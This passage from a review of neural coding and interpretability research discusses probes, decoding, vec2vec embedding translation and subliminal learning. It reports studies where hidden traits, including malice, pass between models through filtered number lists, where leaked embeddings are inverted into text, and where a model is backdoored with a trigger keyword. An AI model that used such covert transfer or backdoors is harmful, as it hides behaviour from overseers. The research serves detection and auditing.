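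Brette's main complaint is that researchers find out what they can infer from a neuron and then suppose that the animal infers it too. He regards loose use of the word "code" as a minor problem. For decades, neuroscientists held that cells in the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem, encode the difference in loudness between the two ears, which helps many mammals locate high-pitched sounds. A few of them noticed that the same cells also responded to the timing, overall level and spectrum of the sound. An experimenter who holds these constant can read the loudness difference off the firing, but for an animal in a forest they vary. In 2018 a study found that experimenters had been recording from the wrong cells. The cells that send signals to other areas respond only briefly, and earlier researchers had missed them.

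The story shows how a correlation can be mistaken for something the system uses, and probes trained on a network's activations carry the same risk. But better recordings exposed the mistake, so the story is a reason to decode more carefully rather than to reject decoding altogether.

Gallistel (2019), in *Our understanding of neural codes rests on Shannon's foundations*, defends the opposite view. He thinks Shannon's theory describes how information gets from the world into the brain. The theory requires a set of possible messages, and the brain's structure determines them. Many of these messages convey quantities, such as distances, directions and durations. For example, an animal that steers by the sun has to subtract the sun's compass direction from its intended course to find the angle at which to keep the sun. Gallistel maintains that nobody can study how neurons process these numbers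 without first asking how neurons encode them.

Brette replies that the animal's behaviour shows only that it flies as if it had done the subtraction. Evidence about the brain is needed to establish whether it contains the two numbers and subtracts them. Researchers can often get this sort of evidence for artificial networks. The weights and activations of the clock-arithmetic network, for example, showed whether it had memorised a table, which its answers alone would not have shown.

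Brette partly agrees with Gallistel about the senses. To respond to light, an animal has to turn it into a biological signal, such as an ionic current. Light and ionic currents are separate physical domains, and it makes sense to ask how noisy or redundant the correspondence between them is. Brette extends this reasoning, with reservations, to the optic nerve, a bottleneck for everything the eye sends to the brain. He doesn't extend it to categories such as trees, because if the mind constructs the category, it isn't out in the world to be transmitted.

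The same distinction applies within a language model. The tokeniser's table is literally a code between two domains, pieces of text and token numbers. But the model receives the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" only as a handful of token numbers, and is not given the fact separately. Calling the result of training an encoding of that fact treats facts as a second domain, but the training procedure contains no such domain.

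### What a reader has to know

The argument depends most on the claim that only someone who already has the code can use it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related point when he wrote that theorists who call something in the brain a signal or a message take out a "loan of intelligence", because they assume that something else in there can understand it. Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues, in *Debt-free intelligence*, count four such loans in the theory that perception is decoding. The brain would have to know in advance which properties things can have, how likely each one is, which properties go with which stimuli, and by what rule the stimuli encode them. It can't have learned any of this by perceiving, since on this theory it needs the knowledge to perceive.

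Gallistel argues that genes supply the code. Davies-Barton and colleagues quote a later article in which he says that the genetic program behind brain development makes the necessary stipulations. Artificial networks are a useful test case because they have no genes and their weights start out random, so any fit between their signals and whatever reads them has to come from training.

Davies-Barton and colleagues apply the test to autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their own input. A narrow layer in the middle makes this difficult. Suppose every input is a picture of one light bar on a dark background, the bar's position varies, and the middle layer has a single unit. To succeed, the network has to make that unit's activation vary with the bar's position, because nothing else distinguishes one picture from another. Engineers call the half of the network before the middle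 layer the encoder and the half after it the decoder. Larger activations might come to mean a bar further to the right in one training run and further to the left in another, and either convention works if the encoder and decoder use the same one.

This is a code even by Merker's definition, and nobody had it before training. The encoder and the decoder both started with random weights, and training adjusted them together until they matched. A decoder therefore has to fit the code, but it doesn't need any knowledge, including prior knowledge of the code.

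Davies-Barton and colleagues accept that autoencoders learn without the kind of loan Dennett had in mind, though they look hard for hidden ones. Nobody labels the training pictures, but designers build in assumptions, such as that the function to be learned is smooth or that the causes behind the data change slowly. Variational autoencoders, a type that works with probabilities, also start from an assumed relation between the hidden causes and the data. Davies-Barton and colleagues conclude that such assumptions are knowledge for the designer but only settings for the network, which never uses them as the content of a message.

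They still prefer to stop describing autoencoders as communication systems. They follow the psychologist James Gibson, who held that information is structure in the light and sound around an animal, and that the animal can become attuned to this structure without looking anything up. Part of their argument is that a lookup table is an explicit, stored list. An autoencoder doesn't store a list of bar positions, but a rule still pairs positions with activations, whether or not anyone lists the pairs.

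Many sensory neurons adapt, firing less and less while a stimulus stays the same. Some researchers think this lets the neurons transmit more information. Brette points out that the extra information is available only to a receiver that can adjust for the shift in the code, and the rest of the brain has no independent access to the stimulus to work out what that shift is. A standard artificial network doesn't have this problem. Its weights don't change while it is in use, so each layer keeps receiving the kind of activations it was trained on.

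Autoencoders do not refute the third step of the argument. The middle activation varies with the position of the bar, but if a technician set that position by turning a dial, the activation varies just as closely with the dial. The decoder's success in reproducing the picture does not make the activation stand for the bar rather than the dial or the pattern of pixels. Joint training explains how two halves of a network come to share a code, but not how that code comes to be about anything outside the network.

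### The regress and the chain

Harnad (2019), in *Codes, communication and cognition*, agrees with Brette that a brain containing a receiver that deciphers its signals would need a homunculus, but doubts that many people believe in one. For Harnad, what happens between the eye and the hand is a causal process that gives the organism its abilities, and it is harmless to call the activity along the sensory pathways a neural code. Brette would have to show that the name stops scientists from explaining something an organism can do. Harnad also applies the homunculus objection to the idea of representation, which Brette wants to keep, by asking what is represented, and to whom.

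Barack and Jaegle answer the regress by breaking the reader down into simpler parts. This strategy comes partly from Dennett, who thought theorists could later explain the intelligence they had assumed. It divides a complicated ability into simpler ones, and divides those in turn, with each stage requiring less understanding than the last, until the remaining operations require none.

In a neural network, the regress ends quickly. Each layer reads the activations of the layer before it, and its multiplications and additions contain no further reader. But these operations understand nothing, so they can't be the source of the signals' meaning. Someone who answers the regress this way has therefore given up the claim that the meaning comes from the reading.

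Brette adds that the brain does not, strictly speaking, decode. A decoder converts signals back into the domain of the original message, as a telegraph operator recovers letters, while the brain converts its activity into more activity. Most layers of a network do the same. The exceptions are at the output, where an autoencoder returns a picture and a language model, with its tokeniser, returns text.

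His remaining objection is that talk of coding suggests a causal sequence, from stimulus to encoder to decoder to behaviour, whereas neurons influence one another in loops, and what an animal does changes what it senses next. Barack and Jaegle reply that a system with loops can still consist of pairs whose members affect each other in a simple way, and that engineers routinely approximate continuous, circular systems by sequences of steps. Biologists also give individual organs functions, such as pumping blood, within an organism that has goals. Brette answers with the example of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two would turn together, but all three are stuck, and someone who studied each pair separately would not find out why.

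The gears illustrate a limit of studying parts, as the XOR cipher does. The point about loops is weaker for standard transformers, because no layer affects an earlier one within a single pass, and loops appear only between one token and the next. Engineers designed transformers this way, so the causal structure that Brette finds missing in the brain is largely present in them.

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, Santoro, Hill, Lillicrap and three colleagues at DeepMind (2019) extended the exchange to AI, arguing that thinking about codes is not enough for building intelligent agents. They didn't claim that networks lack codes. The developers of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, specified its goals and how it interacts with its environment, plans and learns, without relying on ideas about neural coding. Santoro and colleagues accepted that researchers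 could analyse the representations in such a system afterwards, whether or not these meet Brette's criteria for a code.

Santoro and colleagues gave two reasons why coding falls short. First, an agent's own decisions determine what it observes, so there is no ready-made set of stimuli to encode. Second, an agent's representations can't have meaning unless it takes part in a world that responds to it. The first reason applies better to game-playing agents than to today's language models, which begin their training on existing text. Later training by trial and error is closer to what Santoro and colleagues described. The second reason is a claim about where meaning comes from, and it matches Mirski and Bickhard's conclusion. Researchers can accept both reasons and still look for regularities inside a finished network.

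### Reading a script without its key

People have decoded messages without having the code. The best-known case is Linear B, a script that scribes in Crete and mainland Greece scratched into clay tablets more than 3,000 years ago. Nobody had a bilingual text or knew what language the tablets were in. Michael Ventris, an English architect, deciphered the script in 1952, and his collaborator John Chadwick told the story in *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1958).

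The script has close to 90 common signs. That is too many for an alphabet and far too few for a sign per word, which suggested that each sign stood for a syllable. In the 1940s the American scholar Alice Kober noticed groups of words that began alike and ended differently, as words do in inflected languages. She reasoned that where an ending changed, two different signs might share a consonant and differ only in the vowel. Ventris extended this into a grid, putting signs that seemed to share a consonant in the same row and signs that seemed to share a vowel in the same column. He could fill in much of the grid without knowing how any sign sounded.

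He then needed a few starting sounds. One sign was so common at the beginnings of words that it was probably a plain vowel, and he guessed *a*. Two others resembled signs for *na* and *ti* in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could read. If those were right, the sign where the row of *na* met the column of *ti* had to be *ni*. Some of Kober's words occurred only on the Cretan tablets, so Ventris tried reading them as the names of Cretan towns. One began with *a*, had *ni* in third place and could be *a-mi-ni-so*, the port of Amnisos. That gave him *so*, and the grid then gave him *no*. Another word now ended in *-no-so* and began with a sign from the *o* column, which made it *ko-no-so*, or Knossos.

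Each guess let Ventris assign sound values to more signs, and the resulting words were Greek, though he had expected a language related to Etruscan. In 1953 the archaeologist Carl Blegen tried the values on a newly excavated tablet that had not been used in the decipherment. The word beside drawings of three-legged cauldrons read *ti-ri-po-de*, tripods. The words beside drawings of jars matched the number of handles shown, which was four, three or none.

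Ventris deciphered Linear B without already having the pairing of signs and sounds, so someone can break a code without having it first. But he did assume that the marks were writing, that the signs stood for syllables, and that some place names had survived for 3,000 years. He also needed Greek to understand what he had read. Linear A, an older Cretan script, shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can read parts of it aloud, with some uncertainty. They can't translate it, because nobody has identified the language.

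Ventris's decipherment of Linear B recovered a convention that scribes had used. The scribes knew Greek, and the signs had their meanings because of how the scribes used them. His success therefore supports decoding as a method, but not the idea that a code can create meaning.

### Matching two spaces without pairs

No scribes wrote a network's activations, so embedding models are a closer parallel. These networks turn a passage of text into a vector, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Two embedding models give the same passage quite different vectors, possibly with different numbers of dimensions. The obvious way to learn to translate between them is to run both models on the same passages and train on the resulting pairs of vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec,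 a method that learns to translate without such pairs.

An example with maps shows why this could work. Suppose two transparent sheets show the same four towns at different angles, but only one sheet names them. If the towns form a perfect square, one sheet fits over the other in eight ways, counting those that turn it over, and nothing on the sheets favours any of them. If the distances between the towns are all different, the sheets fit in only one way, so someone can name every town on the unlabelled sheet without being told how any of them match.

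Vec2vec searches for such a fit by training networks to translate vectors from one space to the other through a shared intermediate space. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. A vector translated to the other space and back must also return to where it started, and vectors that were close together must stay close after translation. None of these requirements depends on having vectors for the same passage in both spaces.

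For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the target model's own vectors for the same passages, where 1 means an identical direction. In some tests, the translations were accurate enough to match more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without error. Jha and colleagues also used existing tools to turn the translated vectors into text. For some pairs of models, they recovered information about as many as 80% of the documents in a collection of company emails, which makes a leaked database of embeddings a security risk. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found that the original procedure was unstable and needed a lot of computation, and obtained a comparable alignment with a simpler method that translates with a single linear transformation.

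Vec2vec would fail on Morse code because the relations among Morse signals reflect almost nothing about the letters. A codebreaker has to rely instead on how often the letters occur in a language and in what order. In embeddings, distance follows meaning closely enough that two independently trained models arrive at similar shapes, and vec2vec uses that similarity in place of a key. The method also needs broadly the same kind of text on both sides, because embeddings of texts on unrelated subjects may have no common shape.

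Vec2vec also needs a labelled map. Jha and colleagues could tell what an unknown vector was about because they could translate it into the space of a model they could run on texts of their choice. With two unlabelled maps, the method might still match every town to its counterpart, but the match wouldn't help anyone work out which town was Knossos. Vec2vec therefore doesn't need the pairing that Bickhard and Terveen thought every user of a code must have, but it still needs someone who can already interpret one of the two spaces.

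### Numbers that only a relative can use

In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an experiment in *Subliminal Learning* whose result depended on which model was trained on the data. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls. This model, the teacher, then continued lists of random-looking numbers. A filter removed every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format. The researchers trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student had received no instruction about owls.

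They then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. It answered "owl" 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The experiment also worked with other animals and with trees. In another version, earlier training on insecure computer code had made the teacher generally malicious. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students in the control groups.

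The trait usually did not pass to a student built on a different model from the teacher's. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not affect Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, and according to an OpenAI developer, they had started from the same initial weights. The transfer also required training on the numbers, since putting them in the prompt of a copy of the teacher's base model did not shift its preferences.

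Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In a simple case the reasoning is short. Suppose that teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and that the teacher's special training moves its weights by a small amount $\delta$. Its outputs for any input then change by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with each weight. If the student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss and step size $\eta$, its weights move by

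$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The language models were trained for many steps, and only on the numbers the teacher generated, not on its full probabilities, so the theorem explains their behaviour only in outline.

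The same effect appears in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher three extra outputs unrelated to the digits. They trained a student to imitate only these outputs, on images of pure noise, and it then recognised more than half of a standard set of test digits. A student whose initial weights differed from the teacher's did not learn to do this.

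Other researchers have reproduced the effect and found it easily disrupted. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced most of the transfer to a few positions in the data where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. Excluding these positions from training mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts usually did too. A shared starting point may also be less necessary with ordinary text than with numbers. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) describes a way of selecting examples from real datasets that shifts the behaviour of models with different architectures.

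The number lists contain information about owls in Shannon's sense, since a teacher with the preference produces slightly different lists from one without it. A human reader or an unrelated model can use hardly any of this information. The shared initial weights work rather like a key, as one would expect from the argument against encodingism, but they are not knowledge of a code, because no table pairs numbers with owls. Training on the numbers makes the student's weights more like the teacher's, so the student acquires the preference without recovering a message about owls. Brette's word "coupling" describes this process better than "decoding" does.

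### Explaining meaning and doing research

The argument against encodingism is mistaken about readers, but it is right that a pairing between inner states and outer things does not by itself make the states mean those things to the system. Autoencoders, Linear B and vec2vec don't refute this, because in each case the content comes from outside the pairing, whether from the scribes who used the signs or from the researchers who could read one of the two sides. So "the weights encode the fact that Paris is the capital of France" can't explain how a model knows it. At best, the sentence describes a correspondence, and something further has to make that correspondence knowledge.

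A reader doesn't have to know the code beforehand. Training can fit a reader to a code that nobody knew, and a researcher can work one out from its structure. Interpretability researchers therefore don't need to start with a code book or believe in a homunculus. They do supply one of the two domains. If a probe outputs "owl" from a network's activations, the word comes from the labels that a person gave the probe in training. The regularity that lets the probe pick the right label can still belong to the network, and experiments can test whether the network uses it.

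## What a successful readout shows

Interpretability researchers mainly use probes to get labels out of a network's activations. If a probe gives the right labels for new examples, something in the activations must vary with those labels. This doesn't show how much of the computation the probe did itself, or whether the network uses what the probe detected.

### Training and scoring a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 that was not yet a transformer. They wanted to know whether its activations reveal each word's part of speech, and went about it in the usual way:

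1. They took sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts in which annotators had given every word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective.
2. They ran ELMo on the sentences and saved the activation vector that one of its layers computed for each word. ELMo's own weights stayed fixed.
3. They trained a probe on about 40,000 sentences to predict the tag from the vector.
4. They ran the probe on sentences left out of its training and counted the correct tags.

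The simplest probe they used calculates a probability for every tag from the activation vector $h$:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Training adjusts only the matrix $A$ and the constants $b$, which belong to the probe. Researchers call this a linear probe because it only multiplies and adds before the softmax. It tagged 97.2% of the words correctly, but most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could score well by identifying each word and assigning its usual tag.

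### The decoder's dictum

Such a score can show that information about parts of speech is present in ELMo, but not that the information plays any role there. The score alone therefore doesn't show that ELMo represents parts of speech. Neuroscientists often draw this stronger kind of conclusion from brain scans. They show volunteers stripes at two different angles, train a classifier on the activity in part of the visual cortex, and test it on scans it hasn't seen. If it distinguishes the angles better than chance, they take this as evidence that the region represents the angle. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argues that it is false. It defines a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information.

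A serious argument for the dictum starts from the premise that if the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, some other part of the brain must be able to read it. Many neuroscientists think a neuron does this by adding up its inputs with different weights, much as a linear classifier does. If so, the next stage of the brain can read whatever a linear classifier can. Supporters therefore distrust more powerful classifiers, which might extract things that no neuron could.

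Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. Most cells in V5/MT+, a region specialised for motion, respond to the direction of movement, while fewer than half of those in V1, the primary visual cortex, do. Yet in one study a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. The likely reason is a bias in how V1's overall response varies with direction, which has little to do with how its cells are organised for motion. Poor decoding isn't reliable evidence that a region lacks the information either. Researchers could not decode the identity of a face from scans of certain macaque brain areas, although recordings from single cells showed that those areas strongly represent facial identity.

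Some of these problems come from scanners, which blur many cells together, but researchers can record every activation in an artificial network exactly. The argument from similar readers is also stronger for these networks, because much of what a transformer layer does starts with multiplying a vector by a matrix, as a linear probe does. If a linear probe succeeds, the next layer could extract the same property in about one step. But the next layer's matrix may be quite different from the probe's, so finding out whether the network uses the property takes other evidence, such as experiments that change the activations.

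### Readers that can find anything

The more labelings a readout method can fit, the less its success shows about the activations it reads. Eight different activation vectors can be labeled yes or no in $2^8 = 256$ ways. A lookup table, which lists every vector with its label, can reproduce any of these labelings, including one chosen by coin tosses. Its perfect score shows only that the vectors differ from one another.

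Now suppose that each vector has two numbers, so that it is a point in the plane, and that the reader may only draw one straight line and answer yes on one side of it. If no three points lie on a line, the number of labellings it can reproduce is

$$2\left[\binom{7}{0} + \binom{7}{1} + \binom{7}{2}\right] = 2\,(1 + 7 + 21) = 58$$

A random labelling has a 23% chance of being one of these, so a perfect score is now some evidence of a pattern. The restriction weakens as the vectors get longer. With three numbers per vector and a plane instead of a line, the reader can reproduce 128 labellings, and with seven numbers it can reproduce all 256. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe can fit any yes/no labelling of 1,025 points in general position.

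Testing on new examples rules out a lookup table, which has no entries for them, but not a probe that computes the answer itself. If a network's activations just copy a whole number from the input in binary, a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to report whether the number is prime, and it would be right about numbers that weren't in its training data. The activations determine the answer, but the probe does all the arithmetic. As Hewitt and Liang point out, if activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

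Hilary Putnam described a more general version of this problem in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary object carries out every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B for eight steps. A rock observed at eight successive moments is in a slightly different physical state each time, because its atoms move. If we label the first, third, fifth and seventh of these states A and the others B, the rock has gone through the machine's sequence. The labelling is again a lookup table, and any of the other 255 labellings would have been just as easy. John Searle similarly wrote in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movement of its molecules would match the program. He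 concluded that nothing is a computer in itself, only relative to someone who interprets it as one.

David Chalmers replied to Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. An object that really carries out a computation would also have gone through the right states from a different start or with different inputs. If the computation has several parts, each has to correspond to a separate part of the object. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson added another condition in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess, provided we translate chess positions into states of the water and the resulting states back into moves. If a chess program with access to the waterfall would be no faster or simpler than one without it, then the translation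 is computing the moves and the waterfall is not contributing to them.

People still choose these conditions, as a follower of Searle might object. But a chess computer meets them and a rock doesn't, however anyone interprets the rock.

Both replies apply to probes. Testing a probe on new examples is a modest version of Chalmers's condition, since the mapping must hold for cases that weren't used to set it up. Applying Aaronson's condition means finding out how well the same probe would do without a trained network. Researchers have tried to measure this by testing probes on tasks that the network can't help with and on activations from untrained networks.

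### Controls for the probe

In Hewitt and Liang's control task for parts of speech, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag. If "cat" gets the tag for adverbs, it keeps that tag in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

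| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe, of a kind common at the time, learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it did slightly better on the meaningless version. It also often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the annotators had tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined one cue for names with another for the plural, and so created a category that the activations did not mark.

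They also probed a version of ELMo that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers that combine information across the sentence. The linear probe got 96.3% of the tags right on this network, compared with 96.6% on the second layer of the fully trained one. Accuracy was therefore almost the same whether or not these layers were trained, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the random one. This suggests that the probe depended less on recognising individual words when it read the trained layer.

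In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected to the preference for simple probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A network calculates its activations $H$ from the sentence $X$, so they can't contain more information about a property $Y$ than the sentence does:

$$I(Y;H) \le I(Y;X)$$

By the data-processing inequality, a network's activations can't contain more information about any property of a sentence than the sentence itself does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much, even in a network with random weights. In that case, a probe isn't needed to establish whether the activations contain grammatical information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to estimate the amount should use the most accurate probe available, since a weaker one gives an underestimate.

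The argument is correct for Shannon's measure of information. But Hewitt and Liang were interested in how hard the information is to extract, and only the measure of usable information accounts for that difficulty.

Control tasks have their own weakness, because they assume that a network can't help with random tags and that any success is therefore due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the tags from the language model itself through a trained prompt, without a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, so it was the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Success on random tags also depends on the network's activations, since activations that make it easy to tell words apart make it easier to memorise a tag for each word.

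Researchers still use these controls, and the better studies adapt them to a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the right answer when patched in. Earlier states recover it more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average advantage was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

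*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, goes further and takes high selectivity to mean the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is true only in the weak sense of "encodes". High selectivity makes it less likely that the probe memorised its answers, but the network may still not use the property.

### Reading networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they tested a very large number of places in its brain without correcting for how many would pass by chance, and found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did something similar with BERT, a transformer from 2018. They gave it random weights, ran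 it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Whether the review was favourable correlated with several of the main directions in which these averages varied. A simple probe could also predict whether the review was favourable better than chance for sentences it hadn't seen.

The two results probably have different explanations. The correlations resemble the salmon result, since about one in twenty would pass the usual threshold by luck. The probe's success probably depends more on the words. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so the average retains some information about which words are in the sentence, and a word like "awful" is strong evidence of the reviewer's opinion. In that case the activations do contain information about the opinion, but it came from the sentence, and the network has learned nothing about opinions.

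Méloux and colleagues therefore suggest repeating every analysis on copies of the network with random weights, and accepting a finding only if the trained network clearly does better. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. They consider it a very weak test, because a probe can pass it and still pick up information the trained network doesn't use. They cite experiments from 2021 in which probes recovered properties that networks had only carried over from their word vectors.

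Researchers have found the same problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter, and with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features without using labels. Both have produced plausible-looking explanations from random networks. Méloux and colleagues think all these methods fail because the data usually fit several incompatible explanations. They want researchers to state in advance which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Once those choices are made, which explanation is best is a matter of fact, although a different purpose may call for a different explanation. They also want every explanation to include an estimate of its uncertainty, like the confidence intervals reported in clinical trials.

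### Networks that look alike

Readouts can also mislead when researchers compare two networks. In a common method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), they give both networks the same inputs, measure the distance between the activation vectors for each pair of inputs within each network, and check whether the two lists of distances are similar.

RSA compares distances, so it can miss differences in what individual units do. Suppose two networks each register the position of a dot with two units. In the first network, one unit tracks left and right and the other tracks up and down. In the second, the same activations are rotated by 45 degrees, so each unit tracks a diagonal. The distances between the activations for different dot positions are the same in both networks, so RSA finds a perfect match. But switching off the first unit would leave the first network unable to distinguish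 left from right, and the second unable to distinguish positions along one diagonal.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues tested this in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (ICML 2026), using networks that recognise handwritten digits. They changed how the units were organised by adding a term to the loss. RSA and two similar measures showed no significant difference between the altered networks and the others, yet the networks differed in which parts of the input influenced them, how their units were connected and how well they handled unfamiliar images. The last difference shows that the measures missed a change that mattered in practice. Bertram and colleagues also found, in both brains and models, that a small, unrepresentative group of units can be enough to make two systems look alike.

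RSA is still the right tool for some questions, such as what information is available to a later layer. It ignores rotations, which is reasonable here because that layer's weights can undo them. But an RSA result doesn't show that two networks reach their answers in the same way, and neither do vec2vec's translations between embedding models.

### Reading weights without running the network

All of these methods need activations, so they can only find what shows up on the examples someone runs through the network. A network might misbehave only when its input contains a particular keyword, and a researcher who never tries that keyword won't see the misbehaviour in the activations. The weights determine what happens for every input, so a reader who understood them could in principle find the keyword without trying it. But such a reader has no labelled examples to learn from.

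Ahmed attempted such a readout by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text. Claude grouped the vehicle outputs correctly and was good at small calculations. Some of the numbers in these networks are running averages that start at 1 and keep nine-tenths of their old value at each update. Ahmed had stopped training some networks after three updates, and Claude correctly worked out the number of updates from values close to $0.9^3 = 0.729$. To do this, Claude relied on its existing knowledge of the default settings of PyTorch, the software used for training.

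Claude did much worse when it had to say what the numbers represented. One network sorted satellite images into six types of land cover with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude said with 70% confidence that it had been trained on photographs of animals. Claude correctly noticed a unit that responded to dark green and favoured output 4, but concluded that output 4 meant "frog" when it meant trees. Ahmed also tested a version of this network after only three updates, when its accuracy was 36%. This time Claude listed types of scenery, with 3% confidence, and named four of the six classes, more than it had for the accurate network.

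Most of these experiments were single runs, and Claude had no calculator. Following 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible in one reply, so the results don't rule out Claude doing it with tools. Ahmed didn't ask it to compute a network's output for a given image, which would have been a more direct test. Models trained to read weights can do better. Ahmed cites Weight Oracles, a project whose models simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy, while ordinary code handled the operations that don't involve weights. However, simulating a network is a way of running it and doesn't explain what its numbers stand for.

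Goworek and colleagues got more encouraging results with networks that play simple games. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each identified the right game in all 12 attempts but fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, so they must have been getting information from the weights. They relied mainly on the first layer, whose inputs correspond to squares of the board. The prompt specified which inputs stood for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If nothing ever appears on a square during training, the weights leading from it keep their small initial values. The sizes of the weights therefore show roughly where things appeared, and a person can recognise the paddle's row in Breakout from a simple plot.

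A reader of weights may also succeed without understanding them, by repeatedly changing them and checking the results until it finds an improvement. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models that read, repair and write weights, limits computing time and the number of edits to prevent this. It concludes that models can write simple working controllers from scratch but are not yet precise enough to fix particular faults in large language models without causing other damage.

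Goworek and colleagues also tried to find hidden behaviour. They trained two small language models and poisoned one of them so that it would write gibberish whenever it encountered a certain keyword. Astra then read the weights of both as plain text, without running any code. When the poisoned data was present throughout training, Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs. It relied on a handful of rare tokens whose vectors had changed during training in only one of the models. It mistook these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which Goworek and colleagues had drawn from the whole vocabulary. None of the runs found the keyword, so an auditor who relied on them would have correctly rejected the poisoned model but then looked for the wrong trigger.

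## What makes an internal state a representation

A probe can read a property from a network's activations even if the network never uses that property. Calling those activations a representation of the property is a stronger claim, because they would have to stand for it within the network itself. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that represents, from its content, what it represents. A paper map of Toronto has ink on paper as its vehicle and the layout of the streets as its content. In a neural network, the vehicle would be a pattern of activations, and the content might be that a noun is plural.

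Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" both for what a network represents (the content) and for the internal state that represents it (the vehicle). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers should keep the two apart because they raise different questions. One question about content is whether a language model represents people and places or only patterns of words, while a question about vehicles is whether it does so with single neurons or with directions across many neurons.

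### More than a correlation

*Use and usability* (2026) argues that information alone provides no basis for calling a state a misrepresentation. Its example is people who put on prism glasses, which shift everything they see to one side. At first they reach for objects in the wrong place, but the activity in their visual systems varies with the scene as closely as anyone else's, so a measure of information would not detect the error. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) says that a representation can be false, unlike information, which is always true.

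Information also doesn't determine what a state is about, as the example of the light bar and the dial showed. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds the requirement that the system's further operations depend on what the state is about. This is hard to apply directly, since a network's layers only multiply and add numbers. A practical test is to change the state and see whether the system acts as though the thing the state stands for had changed.

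Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out four conditions along these lines. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if:

1. *Information:* R carries information about z, in Shannon's sense.
2. *Exploitability:* S can use this information.
3. *Behaviour:* using it enables S to behave robustly in ways that involve z.
4. *Role:* R is part of the mechanism that causes this behaviour.

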